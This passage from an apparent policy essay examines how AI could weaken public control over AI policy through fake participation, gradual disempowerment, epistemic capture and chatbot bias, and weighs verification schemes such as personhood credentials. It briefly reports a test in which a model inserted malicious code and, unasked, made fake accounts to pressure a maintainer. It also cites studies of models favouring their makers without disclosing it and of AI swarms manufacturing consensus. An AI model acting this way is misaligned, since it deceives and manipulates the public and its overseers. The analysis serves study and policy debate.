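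Even a bill that Congress passed quickly would take time to have much effect. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If it became law in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028.

### Why institutions serve people

All these routes work only if officials have some reason to care what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI could remove much of that reason. They call the result gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even if no AI system seizes power.

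Institutions serve people partly because of explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need people to function. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers, and clerks who will carry out its orders. Even a government that never holds an election will run short of money and obedience if it treats all these people badly enough.

The essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* suggests that this need was unusually strong in industrial societies. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike. Governments came to rely on taxing huge numbers of ordinary people and, in wartime, on their willingness to fight.

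AI reduces how much companies and states need human work. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better or more cheaply will lose business to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. This makes strikes less effective. If all of a country's production depends on human work, a strike that stops a tenth of that production cuts the country's output by 10%. If only a fifth of production depends on human work, a strike that stops a tenth of that fifth cuts output by 2%, and the government can hold out for much longer.

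People must then rely more on explicit controls, such as votes and legal rights. Today a government might fund schools because voters demand them or because employers need skilled workers. Once employers no longer need those workers, parents can rely only on their votes and legal rights.

Losses of human influence over the economy, culture and the state also reinforce one another. Companies that earn more with fewer workers can spend more on lobbying, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has good reason to please them. If AI also makes most of what people read and watch, it can influence whether people mind these changes.

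Fake participation undermines explicit controls just as governments come to depend less on people's work and cooperation. A government that misjudges its public today will often find out, because people strike, move away or stop cooperating. As those warnings weaken, officials must rely more on comments, polls and campaigns to judge public opinion, so the same number of fakes does more harm.

Fake public participation may not need a human organiser. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and, without being asked, made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

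### Cause, accelerant or side issue

In a hypothetical country, every public comment comes from a real person, every poll is accurate, and officials know exactly what the public wants done about AI. But AI does nearly all the work, a few companies that own it pay nearly all the taxes, and machines staff the police and the army. The public keeps its influence as long as leaders obey election results, but if leaders ignore an election, people have very little work, tax money, or police and military service left to withhold. Accurate polls would not help them then, and could even show the government which towns to watch.

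Governments that live off natural resources are a rough parallel. In the discussion of *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, one commenter cites a theory that rulers provide only what serves their own short-term interests. A ruler who needs skilled workers will pay for schools and roads, but one with gold near the ports can do without either. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, so this outcome isn't inevitable. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that explicit controls are more likely to survive if they are strong beforehand.

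In the reverse case, fakes have made every comment period and poll useless, but the government still needs its people. Officials make more mistakes about AI, such as approving data centres that residents hate. They then lose elections, face strikes or watch workers leave, all of which are hard to fake. Policy changes slowly and clumsily, but it usually moves back towards what people want.

This works less well for dangers that people can't see. Residents notice a data centre, but they are unlikely to strike over a missing safety test for a model they have never heard of. By the time such a mistake is obvious, it may have done serious damage.

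Fake participation therefore probably speeds up gradual disempowerment rather than causing it, since disempowerment could happen without any fake comments. The public has its best chance to strengthen explicit controls while governments still need workers and taxpayers, but it has to tell officials that it wants them strengthened. Fake participation that drowns out or discredits that message leaves the public less time to act.

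*Democracy isn't ready* similarly considers citizens' loss of leverage a more fundamental risk than bots and deepfakes. It cites research on seven datasets from X between 2018 and 2021, in which bots made up about 20% of the accounts on average and about 43% during the 2020 American election. It also notes that democratic institutions have not yet collapsed. This ranking seems right, but democracy survived those bots while governments still depended heavily on ordinary people. Its survival is weak evidence about what bots could do once that dependence has gone.

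### Disagreements about the thesis

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. If wages disappear, income will go to people who own capital, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The people who run the leading states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of trouble. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the story either depend on AI systems having the wrong goals or end with a few people holding power.

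Defenders of the thesis call some of these answers a shell game, because each expert relies on a part of society outside their own field to solve the problem. An economist may expect the state to solve it through taxes, while a specialist on the state may expect the economy to keep citizens valuable. Property and taxes both depend on a government that chooses to enforce them, so Davidson's remedies work only if the state keeps serving people.

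Another reply in the paper is that formal power can become ceremonial. The British government does a great deal in the King's name, but the King decides hardly any of it. The comparison is imperfect because British kings lost much of their power through war and rebellion, and hardly anyone at the time could have missed it.

This dispute matters less for the public's control over AI policy than it might seem. If a few dozen executives and officials end up making all the decisions, the public will have lost control even though humans are still in charge.

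Davidson also suggests that many problems of oversight could go away if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. One of the paper's authors is less hopeful about such representatives in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. Suppose several local governments are in an arms race and each has a perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make threats they can't withdraw. The author is unsure whether greater intelligence makes such problems easier or harder. Personal representatives would also renew an old difficulty for officials, who would have to check that each one belonged to a real person.

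Another criticism is that the thesis treats people as onlookers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, although people have repeatedly organised against disruptive technology. The November ballots support this criticism, because voters pushed back against data centres within a few years of their spread.

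But resistance can fail. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812 with mostly short-lived results. Jedlička writes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and expects some people to defend AI because their jobs and investments depend on it. Jedlička also writes that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold off a revolution.

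Governments already support many people who contribute little to the economy, which seems to count against the idea that usefulness protects us. A commenter in the shell game discussion replies that the people who do contribute care about those who don't, often because they are family. It is unclear whether this would still protect anyone if AI systems did nearly all the work. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, so their pensions are some evidence that explicit controls such as voting can protect people whose work the economy no longer needs.

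*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* criticises the paper as too optimistic in assuming that institutions serve people fairly well to begin with. It cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who analysed 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that even fairly large majorities who want a policy change "generally do not get it". Other political scientists dispute how much this shows about who holds power, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions.

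If Gilens and Page are right, explicit controls would be a weak replacement for being needed, which makes Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion more worrying.

### Whether corrupted channels get repaired

Davidson's most practical objection is that if people lose power slowly, they can watch it happening and respond better later than they could now. This assumes that they will still have a working way to object, or can repair one that has broken. The sixth premise is that such repairs are hard, because the public has to ask for them through the broken channel. History gives some support for this, but little reason to think the damage is permanent.

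American elections in the 19th century were easy to corrupt. The parties printed their own ballots, often in distinctive colours, so anyone who bought a vote could stand at the polling place and check which ballot the voter cast. Massachusetts adopted a government-printed secret ballot for its state elections in 1888, and most states had followed by 1896. Politicians who had won under the old system voted to replace it, which is a good counterexample to the premise that politicians won't reform a system that elected them.

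From about 1890, southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and other rules to keep Black citizens from voting, and Congress did not effectively end this until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The premise describes this case well, because people who couldn't vote had no way to vote out the officials who excluded them. Winning back the vote took about 70 years and relied on protests, boycotts, lawsuits and allies in the rest of the country.

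Pollsters have recovered from failure much faster. In 1936 the magazine Literary Digest collected more than two million replies and predicted that President Franklin Roosevelt would lose. He won in a landslide, the magazine closed within two years, and pollsters with smaller but better chosen samples took over the business. The Digest's error came from an unrepresentative sample, not fraud, but the election exposed it quickly, and election polls tend to improve because they face this test. No such test exists for a poll on whether companies should need a licence to release an AI model, so a corrupted one could go unnoticed for years.

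Federal comment periods fall in between. Nine years after the fake net neutrality comments, Regulations.gov has restricted automatic submissions but still doesn't check who is commenting. Agencies had little reason to hurry, since no competitor can take over their work the way Gallup took over polling from the Literary Digest.

Most known repairs to broken channels of public influence happened when someone outside the channel could apply pressure to fix it. In 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, had almost no influence at the ballot box, but they could still hurt the city's bus company by refusing to ride. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will have fewer ways to apply such pressure as AI replaces them, so future repairs may be harder than past ones suggest.

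Repairs may also become harder for practical reasons. Jedlička describes how sunk costs and organisational routines can make a choice hard to reverse, even if it was never the best one. A government that had replaced its tax inspectors with AI and trained no new ones for 20 years could not quickly put people back in charge, even if an honest poll showed that nearly everyone wanted it to.

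## Epistemic capture and manufactured agreement

An honest poll can show what people want without showing how they came to want it. Suppose a pollster draws a perfect probability sample and finds that 60% of Americans oppose licences for companies that build frontier AI. Every respondent is real and sincere, so the poll contains no fake participation. But most of them formed their view by asking a chatbot built by a company that would need a licence. An official who follows the poll is doing what the public asked, yet the public may still have lost some control over AI policy, because the steering loop went wrong at its first step, where people form a view.

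### What the term means

Epistemic capture has no settled definition. *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (Wihbey, 2024) uses "epistemic capture or lock-in" for the danger that AI will shape the preferences and knowledge that people bring to politics. Even a well-designed public consultation would then produce "hollow" results. *Epistemic Capture*, an entry in the unsigned web reference work You On AI Encyclopedia, instead uses the term for concentrated interests shaping the categories and metrics through which people understand a policy field. For example, AI companies might get officials to measure AI safety only by how often chatbots give offensive answers. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) prefers a wider term that covers threats to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

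Epistemic capture here means that a public depends on parties with a stake in its beliefs about a subject to form and check those beliefs. Wihbey's standard is "organic" thinking, which machines have not substantially shaped. This seems too strict, because newspapers, schools and churches shaped people's views long before AI, and someone who learns from a chatbot how a bill works is not captured. The problem arises when a person who doubts the chatbot's answer has no independent source to check it against.

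New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who define regulatory capture as regulation that consistently or repeatedly favours the regulated industry over the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Epistemic capture happens to the public rather than to regulators, and nobody has to intend it. It goes further than persuasion, since a persuaded person can still hear the other side later. It also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people may know exactly what they want and be unable to get it. Under epistemic capture, people could keep every vote and use it as an interested party would like.

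### Synthetic consensus

People who are unsure what to think often look at what others think. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, students did the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students agreed with the actors about a third of the time, and much less often if one actor disagreed with the others. In a 2013 experiment on a news discussion site, researchers gave randomly chosen comments a single fake upvote, which raised their final scores by about 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them.

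Neither experiment was about policy, and some of Asch's students said afterwards that they had known the right answer. But deciding, for example, whether the government should license AI models is much harder than comparing lines, so people may rely more on what others seem to think.

Synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement created by many coordinated fake voices, would exploit this habit. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, January 2026) describes how AI could produce it. The paper defines a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in varied wording, adapt to replies, work across platforms and need little human supervision. The swarm's operator would map online communities and place personas in each. The personas would make the same claim in each community's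 own style and like one another's posts. A reader who belongs to a parenting group and a gun owners' forum would see the same opinion about AI in both, from seemingly unconnected people.

Schroeder and colleagues also worry about the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's average judgement to beat an expert's. It depends on people making different mistakes. If n people's errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent people:

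n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between people's errors (ρ) is 0.1, a crowd of 1,000 gives about as much information as ten independent people. A swarm that led many people into the same error would raise ρ, even if it didn't fool everyone.

Most of this was a forecast when the article appeared. The evidence at the time included fabricated news outlets, deepfakes in several countries' 2024 campaigns, and laboratory studies in which AI-written text changed beliefs. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms to democracy "conditional claims" and note trends that could reduce them, such as people relying more on verified news outlets. Their main historical example is a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They argue that the operation depended on human labour, which AI can now replace, and that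 it also aimed to spread distrust. But the China-linked posts about American data centres, which AI helped to write, did no better. No covert campaign known so far shows a swarm changing public opinion about AI.

### Asking a chatbot about AI companies

Chatbots already have the audience that fake accounts lack. In February 2026, about half of American adults said they use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although the question changed slightly between surveys (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

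In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models discuss the companies that made them more favourably than other companies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 question templates to ask 21 of those companies' models about them. Other models then judged how favourable each answer was. Some models give more favourable answers than others in general, and some stories are worse than others, so the analysis removes both effects, along with those of the question and the judge. The remaining difference is partiality, the extra favour that a company's models show to their maker. A partiality score of 1 would mean that a company's models always gave it the most favourable answers possible and gave every other company the least favourable.

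| Maker | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's score amounts to about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's to less than 0.15. Hardly anyone would notice an effect as small as OpenAI's in a single conversation. One of the more extreme answers came from DeepSeek's newest model, which was given an article about OpenAI accusing DeepSeek of improperly harvesting OpenAI's data. Asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, the model answered no and added that "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic."

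The newest models were the least partial at all four companies with a clear effect. This may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper also can't tell whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident (for example by training on their employees' writing), or whether it arose in the models without the companies' involvement. The cause affects who is to blame, but users get the same slanted answer regardless.

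*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had biased the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and a Gemini model was slightly biased against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models.

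A model can favour its maker without favouring light regulation, and none of these studies measured how chatbots lean on particular AI bills. The indirect evidence points in several directions:

- *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models put AI in about three quarters of their top-five recommendation lists. They also overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 7.5 percentage points more than for similar jobs outside AI.
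- *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. The median answer was 10%, and more expensive models gave higher figures. A company that wanted the public to relax about AI would hardly choose this answer.
- ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots in which support for a policy depended on whether it was already in place. They favoured it in about 70% of answers if it was, and in about 34% if the question presented the same trade-off as a new proposal.

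If the bias towards existing policy extends to AI, it would work against a first licensing law but favour keeping that law once it passed. There is no federal AI licensing law yet, so for now the bias would probably help companies that don't want to be regulated.

### What persuasion experiments imply for slow capture

AI is very good at changing people's minds when they agree to discuss an issue with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. It moved ratings 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

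AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, however, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

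Few people ask a chatbot to argue with them about policy. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot in one group covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. A control group received neither kind of persuasion.

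The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, though the researchers did detect a slight effect with a more sensitive measure that combined three questions. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the arguments heard more than twice as many as people whose conversations offered few, but they were no more persuaded. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

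The gap between 1 and 21 points probably overstates the difference in lasting opinion, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. If that effect shrank to about 15% of its original size, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, only about three points would remain after some months.

Fading also limits how far small covert effects can add up. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinion by *a* points every eight weeks, and people keep a share *r* of the earlier shift over each period. The total shift then levels off at *a* / (1 − *r*). If an effect fades steadily to 15% over ten months, people keep about 70% of it every eight weeks, so one point per period would level off at 1 / 0.3, or a little over three points. This is only an illustration, since no such experiment has lasted for years, and weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear growth.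 A three-point shift could decide a close local vote on a data centre, but it could not turn a public that supports regulating AI by 60% to 30% against regulation.

The greater risk is probably that people ask about a subject expecting a neutral answer and get a slanted one. Velez and colleagues tested something close to this in a smaller experiment before their main test. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument about basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. A company could slant its chatbot's answers when users ask about an AI bill, without having to raise AI policy in unrelated chats.

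Such questions are still fairly rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Conversations about AI bills must be a small part of that. The share could grow, though, and a person who has never heard of a bill may have little else to check the chatbot's account against.

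### When machines write and machines read

AI can also come between the public and officials after people have formed their views. According to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), at least seven American federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments. The IRS has no such system but is considering one. Its lawyers are looking into whether it would meet the legal requirements for reviewing comments, Zank reports in *The IRS may turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments*. Many people now write their comments with AI, so officials may soon rely on AI summaries of AI-written comments without reading the comments or the conversations that produced them.

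Suppose a warehouse worker tells a chatbot that scheduling software has made her shifts dangerous and that she wants the government to ban it. The chatbot turns this into a polite request for clearer reporting rules, which she sends without reading closely. The agency's software files it under "requests for clarification". That category fits the comment she sent, but the agency's officials never learn that she wanted a ban.

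Spangher and colleagues found that models tend to soften opposition when they write comments. They had five models comment on proposed rules from 558 federal dockets and compared the results with comments from real people. Between 18% and 30% of the models' claims matched something a person had said. Outright opposition made up about 5% of the models' claims, compared with 30% of people's. Arguments from personal experience made up 5.8% of people's claims and 0.8% of GPT-5 mini's.

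When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government bodies or industry and least often with labour unions. One of Meta's Llama models agreed with only 26% of the unions' claims. Instructing a model to write as a particular kind of commenter did not fix this skew. Other human commenters also disagreed with unions fairly often, but less often than the models did.

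These results are a reason to test AI summaries, but they do not show that the summaries are biased. The benchmark measures what models write about a rule, and a model that rarely produces an objection unprompted may still summarise one accurately when it appears in a comment. The models tested are also old. A fair test would give a current model a docket that experts had already summarised, then check whose arguments it left out.

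Omissions would matter, because comments change rules. In the same data, agencies took wording directly from 11% of the comments matched to provisions that changed and 26% of those matched to new provisions. The agency's duty to answer significant comments offers some protection, because a union with lawyers would probably notice that its argument was missing and could sue. The warehouse worker has no such remedy, because her real objection never reached the docket.

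Some researchers want AI not only to summarise but also to help large groups of citizens find common ground. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports this but warns that a system could manufacture consensus through persuasion. The safeguards it proposes include having people validate what the AI writes and offering them several options instead of a single recommendation.

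### Feedback between models and their users

A belief that a chatbot encourages can become part of a later model's training data. A user asks a question in a way that reveals an opinion, and the chatbot agrees. The Star's *AI echo chambers* (2024) reported on American research that found chatbots doing this. The user becomes more confident and repeats the opinion online. An AI company then trains its next model on text that includes the user's posts, and the new model repeats the opinion to other people.

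*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the middle step of this cycle, in which someone holds a belief mainly because an AI system endorsed it or keeps affirming it. Outsiders can also contribute to the cycle. Schroeder and colleagues cite the "Pravda" network, which copied pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of websites with few visitors, apparently so that AI companies would collect them as training data. The Wire by Acutus also invited AI companies to collect its articles.

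There is some evidence for each step, but much less evidence that the whole cycle entrenches beliefs across a population. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* imagines people falling into self-reinforcing cycles that AI systems oversee, and it labels itself speculative fiction. A chatbot that echoes its users would also harden the views of people who oppose a data centre as much as the views of people who support it. That would make disagreements harder to settle, but it would not give any one party control of what the public believes.

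### Whether rivals prevent capture

The main objection to fears of epistemic capture is that AI companies, political parties and news organisations compete, so none of them can control what everyone believes. There is good evidence for this. People can ask one company's chatbot about another company, and Google's models showed no detectable favour to Google. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both left- and right-leaning ones. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, where independent auditors can look for it.

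Exposure also harms the company. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT challenged people's misconceptions about economics and persuaded them less if they had first read that it was politically biased. The industry is also divided on regulation. Anthropic has funded a group that wants stricter rules, while OpenAI's president has funded one that opposes many state AI laws.

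Competition works less well against a bias that all the competitors share. Every AI company gains if people think AI is useful and worth paying for, and all 11 models in that study were biased towards recommending AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Models may also make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. The middle 90% of the 241 models' estimates of existential risk lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models' agreement is weak evidence that they are roughly right, though they all could be. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the formula for crowds implies that all 241 would provide about as much information as two independent opinions. In that case,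 someone checking a chatbot's answer about an AI bill would learn more from a reporter or union that had done its own research than from a second chatbot.

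## Checking who is taking part and punishing fraud

Competition between chatbots may help people form their own views about AI, but it doesn't help officials determine whether a comment came from a real person. Officials can check in several ways, from using software that judges the text to requiring cryptographic proof that each commenter is a distinct human. American agencies already use some of the weaker checks. The stronger ones would stop far more fraud, but they could reduce privacy and prevent some people from taking part.

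### Text detectors and pattern analysis

A text detector estimates whether AI wrote a comment. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 are AI-written forgeries and 3,000 come from real people who asked a chatbot for a draft. A perfect detector would flag 3,500 comments, and only one in seven of those would be fake. It would also miss any forgery written by a person. Real detectors make mistakes too, but even perfect accuracy would not show who sent a comment, which is what the agency needs to know.

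Pattern analysis looks for signs that comments share a source, such as repeated wording, internet addresses or arrival times. Richard Revesz, who then ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, wrote in 2024 that one agency had used software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At two minutes a comment, that would save 9,000 hours of reading. The software might have saved almost no time if AI had reworded every copy.

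Pattern analysis found the suspicious groups in the Project Jupiter docket, but it could not show who was behind them. It also has trouble distinguishing fake campaigns from real ones, because real supporters often write in a burst after someone asks them to. Schroeder and colleagues want social media platforms to run this kind of analysis continuously and let outsiders audit it, though they expect attackers to train their accounts to imitate genuine campaigns. The researchers aim to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover, which is more realistic than stopping all of them.

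### A number that anyone could change

Commenters could fraudulently inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov without AI or fake people. A commenter who attached a file could say how many people it represented, and the site added that number, up to 999,999, to the displayed count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

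They published a post about the problem in July, and the General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. They don't know whether their post prompted the change. Either way, the fix took about two months and didn't require a public campaign, which makes it a small counterexample to the premise that corrupted channels are hard to repair.

But the old counts are still on the site. A maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody inflated this number, but they can't think of another explanation. Other gaps between comments received and posted are innocent, because the EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments as a measure of public interest in a proposed rule about federal grants, when the site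 had posted 164,654.

### New Mexico's confirmation emails

On 7 August 2026, New Mexico's Environment Department began sending an automatic email to anyone who gives an email address with a comment. The recipient can confirm the comment or report that they did not send or authorise it. The department says this would have let the people named on the roughly 42 disputed Project Jupiter comments report them promptly. That is probably true, although several of them found out without it, through emails thanking them for comments they had not made.

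Email confirmation works when a forger uses the victim's own address. Someone filed a comment in state representative Cristina Parajón's name using her official legislative address, according to Source NM. Confirmation fails when a forger attaches a real name to a new email account, because the message then goes to the forger. It also fails against invented people, since a program can open the message and click the link.

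The department did not announce what it would do with comments that nobody confirms. If it keeps them, a forged comment will stay in the docket unless the victim notices the email and acts on it. If it discards them and only 60% of real commenters click the confirmation link, it will lose 40% of the real comments. It would be better to read every comment for its arguments but count only the confirmed ones when judging how much interest there is.

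### How a personhood credential works

An identity check requires commenters to prove who they are, usually with an official document or an account that already required one. This blocks most comments from invented people and makes stolen names much harder to use. It also gives the government a list of who criticised its policies.

Steven Adler, then at OpenAI, and colleagues from other companies, universities and nonprofits suggested a way to avoid such a list in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, which need not reveal who. The proposal leaves the technical details open, but a typical design has five steps:

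1. The person's phone creates a long secret number and keeps it.
2. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the person is real and does not already have a credential. It then digitally signs a scrambled version of the secret without seeing the secret itself.
3. When the person visits a website, the phone combines the secret with the website's name to produce a code. The same person always gets the same code on that website and a different one everywhere else.
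4. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof. This shows mathematically that an issuer signed the secret behind the code, without revealing the secret or the person's name.
5. The website checks the proof and refuses the comment if it has already accepted one with that code.

A comment website could use the docket number in place of its own name. Each person could then comment once on each proposed rule, and nobody could link a person's comment on data centres to their comment on abortion.

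Douceur showed that a system of strangers needs a central authority to stop one party from posing as many, and the credential issuer fills that role. Adler and colleagues assumed that AI could not appear at an office in person or break modern cryptography, so a forger would need a different real person for each extra credential.

### The EU wallet and World ID

A European Union regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an optional phone app that holds official documents. A holder can prove one fact, such as being over 18, without showing the rest of the document, and can use a pseudonym where a service doesn't need a legal name. However, a group of cryptographers warned in 2024 that the planned design would let services link a holder's activities by comparing records. The wallet is mainly for proving identity,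 and it could not do what Adler and colleagues proposed unless that flaw were fixed.

World ID is closer to their design. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb. It checks that each person has not enrolled before and puts a credential on their phone. By mid-2025 it had enrolled more than 12 million people, or about one in 700 worldwide. Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting data in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it in 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

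If a council used World ID to check comments about an OpenAI data centre, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive would decide who counted as a person. That would be a bad arrangement even if the company behaved perfectly, because residents on the losing side would have good reason to distrust the count.

### What each check would stop

A credential would have stopped the student who invented millions of names in the net neutrality proceeding, since none of those people could have visited an issuer. Canvassers would be harder to stop, because one could ask a shopper to tap a phone against a tablet "to get more information" and then use the resulting proof to submit a letter the shopper never saw. To prevent this, the shopper's phone would have to display the letter and ask for approval before sending the proof.

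A credential that hides its holder's name also can't stop the holder from entering someone else's name, but it does limit how often this can happen. Submitting the 22 Project Jupiter comments that came from one computer would have required 22 credentials.

| Check | Invented people | Real names used without consent | People who rent out their access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | Flags AI text only | Flags AI text only | Flags AI text only |
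| Pattern analysis | Catches careless forgers | Catches careless forgers | Might notice shared wording |
| Email confirmation | No | Yes, if the email reaches the victim and the victim responds | No |
| Identity check | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes | Limits the number | No, but raises the price |
| Credential, with approval of each comment | Yes | Stops deceptive canvassers | No, but raises the price |

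### The price of renting a person

People who hold a credential can sell a campaign the use of it. Most people never comment on proposed rules, so they would lose nothing they value by selling the right to do so. CoinDesk reported in 2023 that a black market in World ID credentials had appeared in China, with prices as low as $30.

The table shows what a forger would pay at different rental prices for credentials. It includes the cost of the 136 fake comments needed to produce a tie in a docket of 340 real comments, 30% of them in favour. At the GPT-6 Luna price, the text costs too little to visibly change the total once a forger has to pay for credentials.

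| Price of one credential | Cost of 136 fakes | Cost of 10,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| No credential needed | 6 cents | $4.50 |
| $1 | $136 | $10,000 |
| $5 | $680 | $50,000 |
| $30 | $4,080 | $300,000 |
| $100 | $13,600 | $1 million |

Internet providers spent $8.2 million on comments in 2017, and marketing firms falsified more than 8.5 million of them. At $30 each, that money would have rented about 270,000 credentials. Requiring a credential for each comment would therefore have cut the number of fake comments by a factor of about 30, even if the providers had spent their whole budget on renting. The requirement would do much less to protect a small docket on an AI rule, because a trade association could easily afford $4,080, enough to rent 136 credentials.

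Each person who rents out a credential is also a potential witness. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of telling a reporter, and they decide independently, a campaign with 10,000 of them has about a one in 22,000 chance of staying secret, while a campaign with 136 has an 87% chance. These odds are illustrative, but they suggest that credentials would deter huge frauds much better than small ones.

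### Anonymity, exclusion and the power of issuers

Schroeder and colleagues warn that proof of personhood "is no panacea". Millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks put privacy at risk, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names might keep bots out, but it would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, such as an employee who tells a regulator that an AI company skipped its safety tests.

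Americans also have a constitutional right to petition the government, and the courts protect some anonymous political speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets. But in 2010 it ruled that Washington State could generally release the names of people who signed a referendum petition, with possible exceptions for signers who would probably face threats or harassment. So an identity check on comments would not necessarily be unconstitutional, but a court would probably ask why the agency needed names. A credential that hid commenters' names from the agency should be easier to defend.

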